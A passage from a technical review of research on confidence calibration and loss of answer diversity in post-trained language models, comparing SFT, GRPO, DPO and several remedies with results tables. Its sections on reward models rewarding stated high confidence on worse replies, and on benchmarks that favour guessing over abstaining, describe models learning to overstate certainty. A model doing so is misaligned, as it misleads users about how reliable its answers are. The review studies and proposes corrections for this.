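They measured confidence in two ways. For questions with fixed options, they divided the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all the options. For open questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and computed

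confidence = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)].

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning clearly gave the best calibration. According to the paper's abstract, GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but the table only partly supports this. Both methods lowered ECE, and while DPO also reduced AUROC, GRPO left it almost unchanged. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays near 100%. That explains most of the change under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but a smaller share under DPO, where accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6.

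The starting model's developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore tests whether each method can fix an overconfident model, not whether GRPO or DPO would make a well-calibrated one less calibrated.

In the tenth of reading-comprehension answers with the lowest confidence, the GRPO model was much more overconfident than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning. The GRPO model was right 60% of the time with an average confidence of 97%, while the supervised model was right 58% of the time with an average confidence of 61%.

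On trivia questions without reference documents, the GRPO model was also underconfident. In the five lowest bins, its average confidence was about 1% or less, but 14% to 44% of its answers were right. In the next bin, its average confidence was 96% and its accuracy was 67%. Sharpening pushes probabilities towards both extremes, so confidence in a doubtful answer can be too low as well as too high.

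We would expect this difference from the two training objectives, for the same reasons as in the earlier 70/30 examples. If 70% of a certain kind of answer are right, the model minimizes cross-entropy by giving "Yes" a probability of 0.7, but if it is rewarded for each correct verdict, it earns the most on average by always saying "Yes". GRPO used rewards of this kind, including for verdicts on the model's own answers.

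The better-calibrated model was also more useful. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents only when confidence was below a threshold. With the original model, moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of questions that led to a search only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. With the supervised model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system using the supervised model searched for 58% of questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain from always searching.

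Xie and colleagues recommend a short supervised stage after reinforcement learning. For open questions, they trained on the model's own correct answers. On school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the original worked solutions lowered it to 83.1%. They also included examples of right and wrong answers, each paired with the correct verdict, so part of the improvement came from training the confidence measure directly.

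*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also reports that supervised fine-tuning cut expected calibration error to about 7% on common-sense questions and 4% on content moderation. GRPO was 3% more accurate on average but left most confidence scores near 100%. However, only the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering. Once a model has argued for option B, it is almost certain to answer "B", even if it would have argued for C on another run. Some of the apparent overconfidence may therefore come from measuring the answer's probability after the reasoning.

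Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also worsen the ranking of answers by confidence. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that AUROC fell steadily during GRPO while accuracy improved in Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A fall in AUROC means that confidence is less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, and no single temperature can correct that.

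### Restoring calibration after preference training

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, link overconfidence to preference collapse, the loss of minority preferences that Xiao's earlier work described. In their account, preference training makes a model favour one reply in a pair more strongly than the raters did. The model then does the same with pairs outside the training data, and eventually with multiple-choice questions, where it gives one letter nearly all the probability whether or not that letter is right.

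Their experiments document the overconfidence but do not isolate this cause. They chose four models partly for their poor calibration, and they mention that Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. That weakens their claim that the problem is universal.

To analyse when calibration can be recovered, they define a threshold, a\*, as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Below the threshold, in the "calibratable" regime, a model can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some calibration error is unavoidable. They prove that for any accuracy a, some model with that accuracy has an ECE of at most 2|a\* − a|. For example, if the threshold is 60% and the accuracy is 50%, this bound is 0.2.

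The second regime follows from the definition of the threshold, and the theory does not determine where the threshold lies for a real model. If expected calibration error (ECE) is computed only from confidence in the chosen answer, a model could always reach an ECE of zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. Any trade-off must therefore come from limits on what a particular network and training method can learn.

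Their two remedies correspond to the two regimes. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) is ordinary supervised training on factual questions with their correct answers. When each question has one correct answer, a model that matches the frequencies in the data also has the right confidence, as does someone forecasting the lights.

The regularised version (RCFT) also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, which raised accuracy but on its own led to poor calibration. It therefore adds a calibration penalty:

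1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's highest option probability.
2. Calculate the share of correct answers in each bin.
3. Use that share as the target for the highest probability of every question in the bin.
4. Train the model towards these targets and the correct answers together, then repeat.

The penalty cannot work alone. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model on the penalty without the correct answers, it drifted to guessing at random, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

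They trained on 3,000 questions and tested on 2,000 others from the same three datasets. The table gives ECE and accuracy. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number, leaves accuracy unchanged.

| Model | After DPO or RLHF | Temperature scaling | CFT | RCFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195, 62% | 0.113 | 0.024, 64% | 0.090, 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142, 43% | 0.060 | 0.038, 45% | 0.047, 60% |
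| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156, 62% | 0.067 | 0.054, 66% | 0.099, 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201, 63% | 0.080 | 0.065, 65% | 0.098, 83% |

CFT gave the lowest ECE for all four models and had little effect on the quality of ordinary replies. GPT-4 chose the CFT model's replies over the original model's in 46% to 62% of direct comparisons.

The advantage was less consistent on science questions from a different dataset. Temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than CFT for Vicuna (0.022 against 0.033) and about the same ECE for Llama (0.068 against 0.069), while CFT was much better for the other two models. RCFT's large gain in accuracy did not carry over to these questions, where the RCFT and CFT models scored within about 1.5 points of each other.

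Supervised training repaired calibration in these experiments, but instruction tuning damaged it in the 2023 study. The difference in training data can explain these results. Training on factual questions directly penalises a model for putting too much probability on a wrong option, while polished replies to general instructions contain little information about how often the model's own answers are right.

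### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence in its reply, for example as "80%" or "very high", and this stated confidence need not agree with the token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that the stated confidence of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 was substantially better calibrated than their token probabilities.

Preference training can separately distort the confidence a model states, because reward models score the wording of a reply. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took replies from a public benchmark for reward models and made copies that differed only in an added line giving a confidence score from 0 to 10. For replies that the benchmark labels as the better of a pair, one reward model, ArmoRM, preferred the high-confidence copy 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy 89 times. For the worse replies, it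 still preferred the high-confidence copy, by 2,598 to 374.

The added confidence score could even outweigh the quality of the reply. Without confidence scores, ArmoRM preferred the worse reply in 8% of pairs. When the worse reply had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, it preferred the worse reply in 59%. The bias was weaker in a DPO-trained model that Leng and colleagues used as a reward model. When the better reply was shown with high and with low confidence, that model preferred the high-confidence version 1,780 times and the low-confidence version 1,205 times.

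They propose two corrections to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used for RLHF. PPO-M trains the reward model further on copies of the same reply, so that it prefers high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where r is the reward for the reply without its confidence line, r̄ is a running average of such rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If a reply scores 1 above the average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8 to its reward and a confidence of 0.2 subtracts 0.6. If the reply scores 1 below the average, the signs reverse. The method treats a reply's reward relative to the average as a sign of whether it is right, so it inherits any other errors in the reward model.

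On common-sense questions answered without written reasoning, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three. A DPO version of the correction reduced Mistral-7B's ECE on the same questions from 0.177 to 0.051.

The evidence that ordinary PPO causes the problem is more mixed than the paper suggests. Leng and colleagues write that it worsens calibration compared with the supervised model, but for Llama3-8B it lowered ECE in 9 of 12 tests. For Mistral-7B it raised ECE in 8 of 12, by less than 0.02 each time. The prompts in ordinary PPO did not ask for a confidence score, so the reward model had few chances to reward high ones. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one and the reward model was uncorrected, Llama3-8B's ECE rose above the supervised model's in 9 of 12 tests. The bias therefore seems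 to harm calibration most when training rewards stated confidence directly.

Scoring rules can also encourage confident replies. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, so a model scores higher on average by guessing than by abstaining.

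The chat format adds another bias. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the model's own turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Depending on how they asked, average confidence on MMLU was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

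The effect does not depend on the model having chosen the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed each of the four options in the model's turn, including those it would not have picked. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average total was between 198% and 315% for answers in the model's turn and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would have produced higher confidence in the user's answers.

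Their remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for a confidence score. This needs no training and lowered average ECE on MMLU by 0.10 to 0.26. It doesn't change the underlying model, and the totals above 100% show that much of the overconfidence remains.

These tests also limit the earlier finding that stated confidence is better. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked all six tuned models about every option in the chat format, stated percentages had a higher ECE than the probability of the word "true". Three of every four options in this test are wrong, so it penalizes high confidence more heavily than a test of only the models' chosen answers would.

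### When several answers are right

When a question has several correct answers, measures of confidence can err in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues' MACE benchmark contains 12,000 questions that vary in the number of correct answers but keep the same form. The table compares the fall in agreement described earlier with other measures of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's confidence, all in per cent.

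| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Agreement between samples | 51.3 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from entropy over meanings | 60.8 | 45.2 |
| Confidence from token probabilities | 77.6 | 71.0 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| Probability of "true", with other candidates shown | 88.1 | 87.8 |

As a measure of confidence, agreement between samples is slightly too high for questions with one valid answer. It is 26 points too low for questions with six, because a split between valid answers counts as uncertainty.

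Token probabilities have the same weakness, even in methods that use a single reply. The entropy of the first token rose from 1.22 for questions with one correct answer to 1.68 for questions with six, because different valid answers begin with different words. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true mostly avoids this problem, since the model judges one answer at a time. But the resulting confidence scores were far above the model's accuracy in every case.

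One way to fix this is to add up the probabilities of all the valid answers, but a method that estimates confidence has no list of valid answers. If 6 of 20 replies name acetaminophen, 12 name ibuprofen, and both are known to be valid, their combined confidence is 0.9. Without a list, adding the shares of all the sampled answers gives 1 for every question. When Wang and colleagues tried this, AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

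Their method, Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA), adds up the model's probability for each sampled reply instead of the reply's share of the sample. It can group replies by meaning and drop groups with a low total, though it worked about as well without either step. The reasoning is that guesses tend to scatter over many improbable replies, while answers the model has learned well each have a high probability, so a few of them can give a high total.

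On a mix of questions with one to six correct answers, SCA had an AUROC of 0.767, compared with 0.753 for agreement between samples. The two scored about the same on questions with one correct answer. Wang and colleagues did not report SCA's ECE, and SCA's totals can exceed 1, so it ranks answers by reliability but doesn't give the probability that an answer is right.

The gain may be small because SCA counts a reply every time it appears. A reply with probability p appears in a share p of the samples and adds p each time, so 20 samples give an average total of 20 Σ p², which is 20 times the consistency calculated over exact wordings. A model that always gives the same reply scores 20, and one that divides its replies equally between two valid answers scores 10, so spreading out still lowers the score. If SCA counted each distinct reply once, both models would score about 1, and a model guessing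 among hundreds of possibilities would score much less.

A collapsed model can look better calibrated on such a test than it is. Suppose further training concentrated Llama's answers to the six-answer questions, raising agreement from 35.9% to 61.7% without changing accuracy. The average gap between confidence and accuracy would disappear, but the model would give fewer of the valid answers. On questions with one answer, the same concentration would make it more overconfident.

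Model size has a similar effect. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70B model but only 5.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the smaller model producing fewer of the valid answers, so its steadier confidence partly reflects narrower knowledge.

Pooling single-answer and multiple-answer questions can hide miscalibration on both. If a model has 75% confidence in every answer but is right on 50% of single-answer questions and 100% of multiple-answer questions, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero on a test with equal numbers of each. Its ECE on each kind alone is 0.25, because it is overconfident on single-answer questions and underconfident on multiple-answer questions.

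## How a spread of answers can be restored, and when it should be

Whether to restore a spread of answers depends on how people will use them. A narrow set can help someone who reads a single reply but hurt someone who needs many different ones.

### The case for one answer

Suppose users ask whether a claim is true, and the model assigns it an 80% probability. If the model sampled its verdict in that proportion, it would tell 80% of users "yes" and the rest "no". It would be right 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and no user would know it was uncertain. Replying "probably" every time gives everyone the same accurate information, so the model should express uncertainty in the wording of each reply rather than by varying its verdict. This only works if the model can put its uncertainty into words. A model that always says "yes" without qualification gives equally concentrated answers but is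 overconfident.

A model can also give several equivalent answers in a single reply. For a person with a headache, a list of ibuprofen, acetaminophen and aspirin, with warnings about who should avoid each, is more helpful than one of the three chosen at random.

Concentration also makes a model repeatable. A company can more easily test software that uses a model if the same input always gives the same output, and a clinic would struggle to explain why two patients with identical symptoms got different advice.

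Narrowing also removes bad answers. Dierking and colleagues point out that this is the purpose of post-training, which should make desirable behaviour reliable and undesirable behaviour rare. They accept a narrow default when the model has no information about the user, provided that context can override it. For example, an assistant may suggest a recipe with meat at first, but it should switch once the context shows that the user is vegan.

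### Uses that need a spread

Some requests call for randomness. Baldelli and colleagues asked models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct option placed about equally often at A, B, C and D. A student could exploit a test in which most answers are B, even though no single question is faulty for having B as its answer. Simulating survey respondents is similar because the result is the share of replies that give each answer, not any one reply.

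On contested questions of value, training may turn a slight majority view among raters into the one a popular model gives almost everyone who asks. A reply that sets out both sides avoids this problem, but some requests don't leave room for one.

Sampling many attempts at a hard problem also helps only if the attempts vary. A majority vote over 50 solutions adds nothing if all 50 are the same. The entry *mode collapse* on gwern.net notes that if a model gives the same completion at every temperature, sampling it again does not help in the search for a correct answer.

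Ordinary reward models cannot capture any of these needs because they score one reply at a time, while people's preferences can depend on the whole set of replies. Someone choosing among three story ideas would rather see three different ones than the highest-scoring one three times. Developers deciding how strongly to optimise could account for this by showing raters several replies from each model together.

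### Why a higher temperature often fails

If someone can list the valid answers and their shares, a random number generator can sample from them exactly and with little computation, as Baldelli and colleagues acknowledge. The methods below are useful mainly when nobody can write such a list, as with "tell me a random city", or when the spread has to appear within a longer piece of text.

Raising the temperature is the simplest method and needs no list, but it flattens the probabilities of all tokens, including the thousands that make no sense. Suppose a collapsed model gives ibuprofen a probability of 93.9% and the other three headache drugs 4%, 1% and 1%, while 50,000 other tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root before rescaling. The square roots add up to about 1.4 for the drugs and about 7.1 for the other tokens, so only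 16% of draws name a drug, and 71% of those are still ibuprofen.

Baldelli and colleagues found the same trade-off when they asked 12 models for random numbers from named distributions at seven temperatures between 0.5 and 5. For most models, the share of valid replies held steady up to a temperature of 1.5 and then fell sharply. At a temperature of 3, no model gave more than 30% valid replies.

They measured the error in the valid numbers as a Wasserstein distance, the average distance the samples would have to move to match the target, divided by the width of the range that holds the middle 90% of the target. For Qwen3-14B, the error was 0.246 at the normal temperature and 0.209 at a temperature of 3, compared with about 0.1 after the fine-tuning described below. Even with the best temperature chosen for each prompt in hindsight, ten of the twelve models did worse than their fine-tuned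 versions. Temperature never changes which token ranks first, so it cannot correct a model that gives the wrong number the highest probability.

### Asking for several answers, or supplying randomness

Prompting can restore some variety without changing the sampling settings. Janus's post *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes two early workarounds for text-davinci-002. One presented a request for random numbers as a session in a Python interpreter. The other included examples in which every item was very different from the last. The model had been describing the shapes of letters with the same few rectangles and lines, but it gave fairly accurate descriptions when the examples took a new approach to each letter.

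*Verbalized Sampling* proposes a more general method, in which the model is asked for several answers with their probabilities and a program can then draw one. The method relies on the model being able to describe a distribution it cannot sample from, as GPT-4o did with the 70/30 split. The paper attributes collapse largely to typicality bias, the tendency of people who label preference data to favour familiar text. Such a bias would give familiar answers a small but consistent reward advantage, which strong optimisation would magnify.

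The method depends on the list and the stated probabilities. If the model never lists naproxen, the program cannot draw it. If the user wants equal shares but the model gives its estimate of the typical probabilities, the program will draw accurately from the wrong distribution. A developer can fix this by ignoring the stated probabilities and drawing evenly from the list.

Another option is to put a random number in the prompt, so that the model only has to follow a rule to turn it into an answer. If the target is an equal split among four drugs and the number is 0.62, the model should name the third drug, because 0.62 lies between 0.50 and 0.75. Baldelli and colleagues cite work by Gu and others in which leading models could turn supplied random seeds into a target distribution but failed to sample from it directly.

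String Seed of Thought, a prompting method by Misaki and Akiba, has the model write a random string and then reason from it to an answer. When Baldelli and colleagues tested it on distributions from the training families with new settings, it cut GPT-OSS-20B's error from 0.77 to 0.31. Qwen3-14B's error fell from 0.23 to 0.16, but its share of valid replies fell from 98% to 51%. Qwen3-8B gave a valid reply only 3% of the time. The method also requires a passage of reasoning for every draw, so each draw takes much more computation.

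### Calibration Fine-Tuning

Baldelli and colleagues instead train the model to sample well without help. In their method, Calibration Fine-Tuning, each prompt is a request for one random number from a named distribution with stated parameters, such as a normal distribution with a given mean and spread. Because the prompt determines the target distribution, a program can generate all the training data.

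The program first turns each distribution into a finite list of numbers, written to a fixed number of decimal places, with a probability for each. There are two ways to train on this list.

Soft-target training gives the model the correct probability for every possible next token. The program arranges the valid numbers in a tree, in which each branch adds one token. If p is the text so far, the target probability of the next token v is

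q(v | p) = total probability of answers that begin with p followed by v / total probability of answers that begin with p.

Suppose the valid answers are 1, 12, 15 and 20, with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 20% and 40%, and each digit is a token. Three of the answers begin with "1", so the first token should be "1" with probability 60% and "2" with probability 40%. After a "1", the reply should end with probability 10/60, or 17%, and continue with "2" 50% of the time and "5" 33% of the time. The answer 12 then has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, as intended. Training draws one answer at a time at random, follows it down the tree of tokens, and at every step reduces the KL divergence from these targets to the model's probabilities.

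Hard-target training draws an answer from the list and fits the model to it with ordinary cross-entropy. Each example contains only one answer, so training has to repeat the same prompt many times with fresh draws. The researchers used 32 draws per prompt and 1,988 training steps, compared with 189 steps for soft targets.

Both versions freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones (a LoRA adapter). The training prompts covered 24 families of distributions. The tests used those families with new parameters, as well as 12 families absent from training, including a mixture with four separate peaks.

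Across the 12 models, which had 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, the error fell by a median factor of two to four. The next table gives results for four of them before training, after soft-target training and after hard-target training, in that order. The error is for the unseen families, and the last column gives accuracy on 100 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Error | Distinct replies to open-ended prompts | Mathematics |
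|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.36 / 0.18 / 0.17 | 23% / 39% / 30% | 69% / 48% / 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 / 0.10 / 0.12 | 11% / 49% / 36% | 86% / 90% / 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.25 / 0.14 / 0.16 | 7% / 32% / 21% | 90% / 89% / 86% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 / 0.15 / 0.11 | 36% / 73% / 77% | 62% / 2% / 3% |

A few extremely large numbers roughly doubled GPT-OSS-20B's error before training, so its improvement looks bigger than it was. The gains held across four wordings of the prompt. Every fine-tuned model had a lower divergence from the target token probabilities on its worst wording than the original model had on its best.

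#### Transfer to open-ended requests

The training used only numbers, but it also changed how models answered requests such as "think of a city". Across 102 such prompts, the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability often rose ten- to a hundredfold. The share of distinct replies rose clearly for eight models under both versions, but fell for the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models.

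More variety did not always help. On NoveltyBench, which also rates the quality of replies, the overall score rose for eight of the twelve models. GPT-OSS-20B went from 5.1 to 8.6 different answers in ten replies after soft-target training, but its score fell from 3.8 to 2.2 because the added answers were worse. The open-ended prompts also have no target distribution, so a wider spread there shows that collapse has eased but not that the answers appear in the right proportions.

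The multiple-choice task does have a target. The position of the correct answer became more evenly distributed for most models, but soft-target training made seven models less likely to produce a usable question.

#### What the training costs

GPT-OSS-20B's performance on mathematics was severely damaged. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short replies without reasoning may have taught models to answer too briefly. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same or improved for 11 of the 12 models with soft targets, so the method does not simply flatten every probability.

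Training length matters as well as target type. When the researchers extended soft-target training to 2,016 steps, its error on the distributions was statistically indistinguishable from that of hard-target training. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy in mathematics returned to 69%, but the median number of first tokens it used on open-ended prompts fell from 466 to 166. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy rose only from 2% to 3%. A developer would therefore need to test each model separately, and mixing some worked solutions into the training data would be a sensible precaution to try.

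The content of the training data also affects what transfers. The earlier method Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues used for random numbers and names has the same ideal solution as soft-target training, but it trains only on lists whose items are equally likely. On distributions with other shapes, its divergence from the target was 2.7 to 5.7 times that of Calibration Fine-Tuning. On lists that neither method had trained on, such as fruits and occupations, each method did better on two of the four models tested.

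### Stance-distribution matching

Calibration Fine-Tuning teaches a general skill but does not specify how often a model should express each side of a disagreement. The method of Dierking and colleagues lets the developer set those frequencies directly, while reward optimisation continues to improve everything else.

To the usual penalised objective, they add a requirement that the model's shares of perspectives, p, stay within a set divergence of a target, q. In practice, a second penalty replaces this limit, so training maximises

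expected reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ KL(p ‖ q),

where λ is the weight of the new penalty. It applies to the total probability of each perspective, so moving probability between two wordings of the same view costs nothing.

For a single prompt, they prove that the best solution keeps the distribution that ordinary RLHF would produce within each perspective and changes only how often each perspective appears. If p_R is the share of a perspective under ordinary RLHF, its new share is proportional to

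p_R^(1−α) × q^α, where α = λ/(β + λ).

In the earlier example, raters preferred A by 60:40, the reference model was split evenly, and a β of 0.1 produced a 98:2 split. If the target is also an even split, a λ of 0.1 gives α = 0.5 and a split of 88:12, while a λ of 1 gives 59:41.

Under very strong optimisation, as β approaches zero, ordinary RLHF approaches 100:0, but with the penalty's λ fixed at 1 the split settles at 60:40. Preference matching also aims for 60:40, but here the result depends on choosing an equal target and a λ of 1. With λ at 0.1, the split would settle at 98:2, so a weak penalty preserves the minority view but makes it rare.

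#### How the training works

The practical version estimates the shares from sampled replies:

1. A language model reads each question and rates from 0 to 3 how far it involves the chosen value. The stance penalty applies only to questions rated 2 or 3.
2. The model in training writes eight replies to each of eight questions.
3. A judge, GPT-5.6-Luna, places each reply to a relevant question on a scale from 1 (fully on one side) to 7 (fully on the other).
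4. The program updates a running estimate of how often each stance has appeared, giving most weight to roughly the last 256 judged replies.
5. Each of these replies earns the reward model's score plus λ times the logarithm of its stance's target share divided by its recent share.
6. A reinforcement learning step makes the replies with higher totals more likely.

With λ set to 1, if stance 7 has a target share of 25% and a recent share of 5%, a reply with that stance earns a bonus of ln 5, or about 1.6. If stance 3 has a target share of 8% and a recent share of 30%, a reply with that stance loses about 1.3. Unlike ordinary rewards, the bonus shrinks as a stance becomes more common. Replies that the judge cannot use, such as refusals and incoherent text, receive a fixed penalty, so the model cannot improve its score by avoiding the question.

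The running estimate pools all relevant questions, whereas the theory treats each prompt separately. A model could therefore match an equal target by always taking one side on half of the questions and always taking the opposite side on the other half, even though its collapse index would be 1 on every prompt. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled target is more natural, because what matters in use is how often each perspective appears across relevant conversations. That may be right for a model's overall influence, but a pooled target does not help a user who repeats a question in order to see different views.

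#### Results

The researchers report two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In one, they rewarded the model for favouring achievement over care and set a stance target for attitudes to hierarchy. The model's probability of favouring achievement rose from 43% at the first saved checkpoint to 97%, while the divergence from the stance target fell from 0.58 to 0.24.

In the other run, the reward favoured indulgence, and the target was an even split between individualist and collectivist answers. The divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because the share of neutral answers fell from 24% to 14%. Many of these questions involved both values, so the reward partly conflicted with the target.

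The target gave neutral answers no weight, so the training discouraged them, though many people might prefer a neutral answer on a contested question. A developer could avoid this by giving the middle of the scale some weight. The reported comparisons are with the starting model, not with a run that left out the stance bonus, so they do not establish how much of the change the bonus caused. The measurements depend on the same kind of judge as the training, so any error in its judgement could affect both the training and the measurements.

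### Energy-based fine-tuning

*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) proposes energy-based fine-tuning, a method that needs neither a list of answers nor a judge. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token of a human or example text, but in use the model continues its own text, where early mistakes can lead to later ones. Energy-based fine-tuning therefore lets the model write short continuations and compares them with the real continuation as a whole.

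A frozen copy of the starting model converts each continuation, together with the text before it, into a long list of numbers called features. These come from layers a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. Training tries to make the average features of the model's continuations equal to the average features of real ones. For a sampled continuation ŷ and a real continuation y, the reward in its basic form is

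2 φ(ŷ)·φ(y) − 2 × average of φ(ŷ)·φ(ŷ′) over the other samples ŷ′,

where φ stands for the features and the dot product is larger for more similar texts. The first part rewards resemblance to the real text. The second lowers the reward of a continuation that resembles the model's other samples, so repetition is costly.

The effect is clearest when each continuation is a single word and each word has its own feature. The average reward for a word is then twice its share in the data minus twice its share in the model. Suppose ibuprofen, acetaminophen, aspirin and naproxen have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent in the data, but 94, 4, 1 and 1 percent in a collapsed model. Their average rewards are −1.08, +0.52, +0.38 and +0.18, respectively. Training moves probability away from ibuprofen until the model's shares match the data's, whereas a reward for correctness would be the same for all four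 drugs.

With real features, the quality of the match depends on how well the features distinguish texts. If the network represents ibuprofen and aspirin almost identically, swapping one for the other hardly changes the loss. Matching averages can also miss differences between texts, because a bland text whose features lie halfway between those of two distinct texts could match their average. Jelassi and colleagues note that the method is guaranteed to recover the true distribution only if the set of features is rich enough.

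As in supervised fine-tuning, variety survives only if the data contain different answers to similar prompts.

#### Accuracy and calibration

The main experiments used models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The table compares the best results for Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions with those from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The success rates come from coding benchmarks, and for the single attempt the model picks the most likely token at every step.

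| Method | One attempt | Sixteen attempts | Cross-entropy on unseen data | Feature-matching loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Energy-based fine-tuning achieved about the same accuracy as reinforcement learning without checking whether any program worked. It also had lower cross-entropy on unseen examples than supervised fine-tuning, even though supervised fine-tuning minimises cross-entropy directly. This was true even of a version with no cross-entropy term in its objective. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the cross-entropy, which means it moved the model much further from the distribution of the data.

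Energy-based fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both succeeded on 51.0% of randomly sampled single attempts, so the 1.9 percentage point lead for energy-based fine-tuning over sixteen attempts suggests that its answers had slightly more useful variety. The method also helped with raw code that had no tests, reaching 54.8% single-attempt accuracy, compared with 50.4% for supervised fine-tuning. On translation, it scored slightly better than both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

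Jelassi and colleagues call a model calibrated when its average features match those of the data. This is closer to distributional calibration than to confidence calibration, but is not the same as giving equivalent answers in the right shares. Coding and translation tests do not measure those shares, so the effect on a prompt such as the headache question is unknown.

### What each method needs and costs

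| Method | Needed beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Nothing | More invalid replies, and the favourite stays the favourite |
| Several answers with probabilities | A program to make the draw | Longer replies, and no answers beyond the list |
| Random seed in the prompt | Target shares and a source of random numbers | Reasoning for every draw |
| Calibration Fine-Tuning | Exact distributions for the training prompts | A short training run, and possible loss of other skills |
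| Stance-distribution matching | Target shares of stances, a reward model and two judges | A judgement of every relevant reply during training |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | Example replies with the desired variety | Sampling during training, so each step is slower |

Calibration Fine-Tuning needs exact targets only during training, so it suits requests whose answers nobody can list. But the developer gives up control over how often the model gives each answer, such as a particular city, because the training doesn't specify it. Stance-distribution matching offers that control, but someone has to choose and justify the target. Energy-based fine-tuning takes its target implicitly from the example replies, so if 90% of them recommend ibuprofen, the method treats 90% as the correct rate.

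Among the remedies covered earlier, preference matching needs correctly scaled rewards, inverse probability scaling needs a way to group replies by answer, and LP-SFT needs only the base model's probabilities.

A developer also has to decide which prompts should get a spread of answers. For a factual question, spreading probability over several answers makes the model wrong more often, and the repairs for overconfidence work by training on the one correct answer. Baldelli and colleagues did not measure confidence in factual answers, so their results do not show whether better random sampling affects that confidence. Training on both kinds of prompt could teach a model to vary its answer when asked for a random city and to give the same answer each time when asked for a country's capital. A test of this would have to measure calibration separately for random choices and factual answers.
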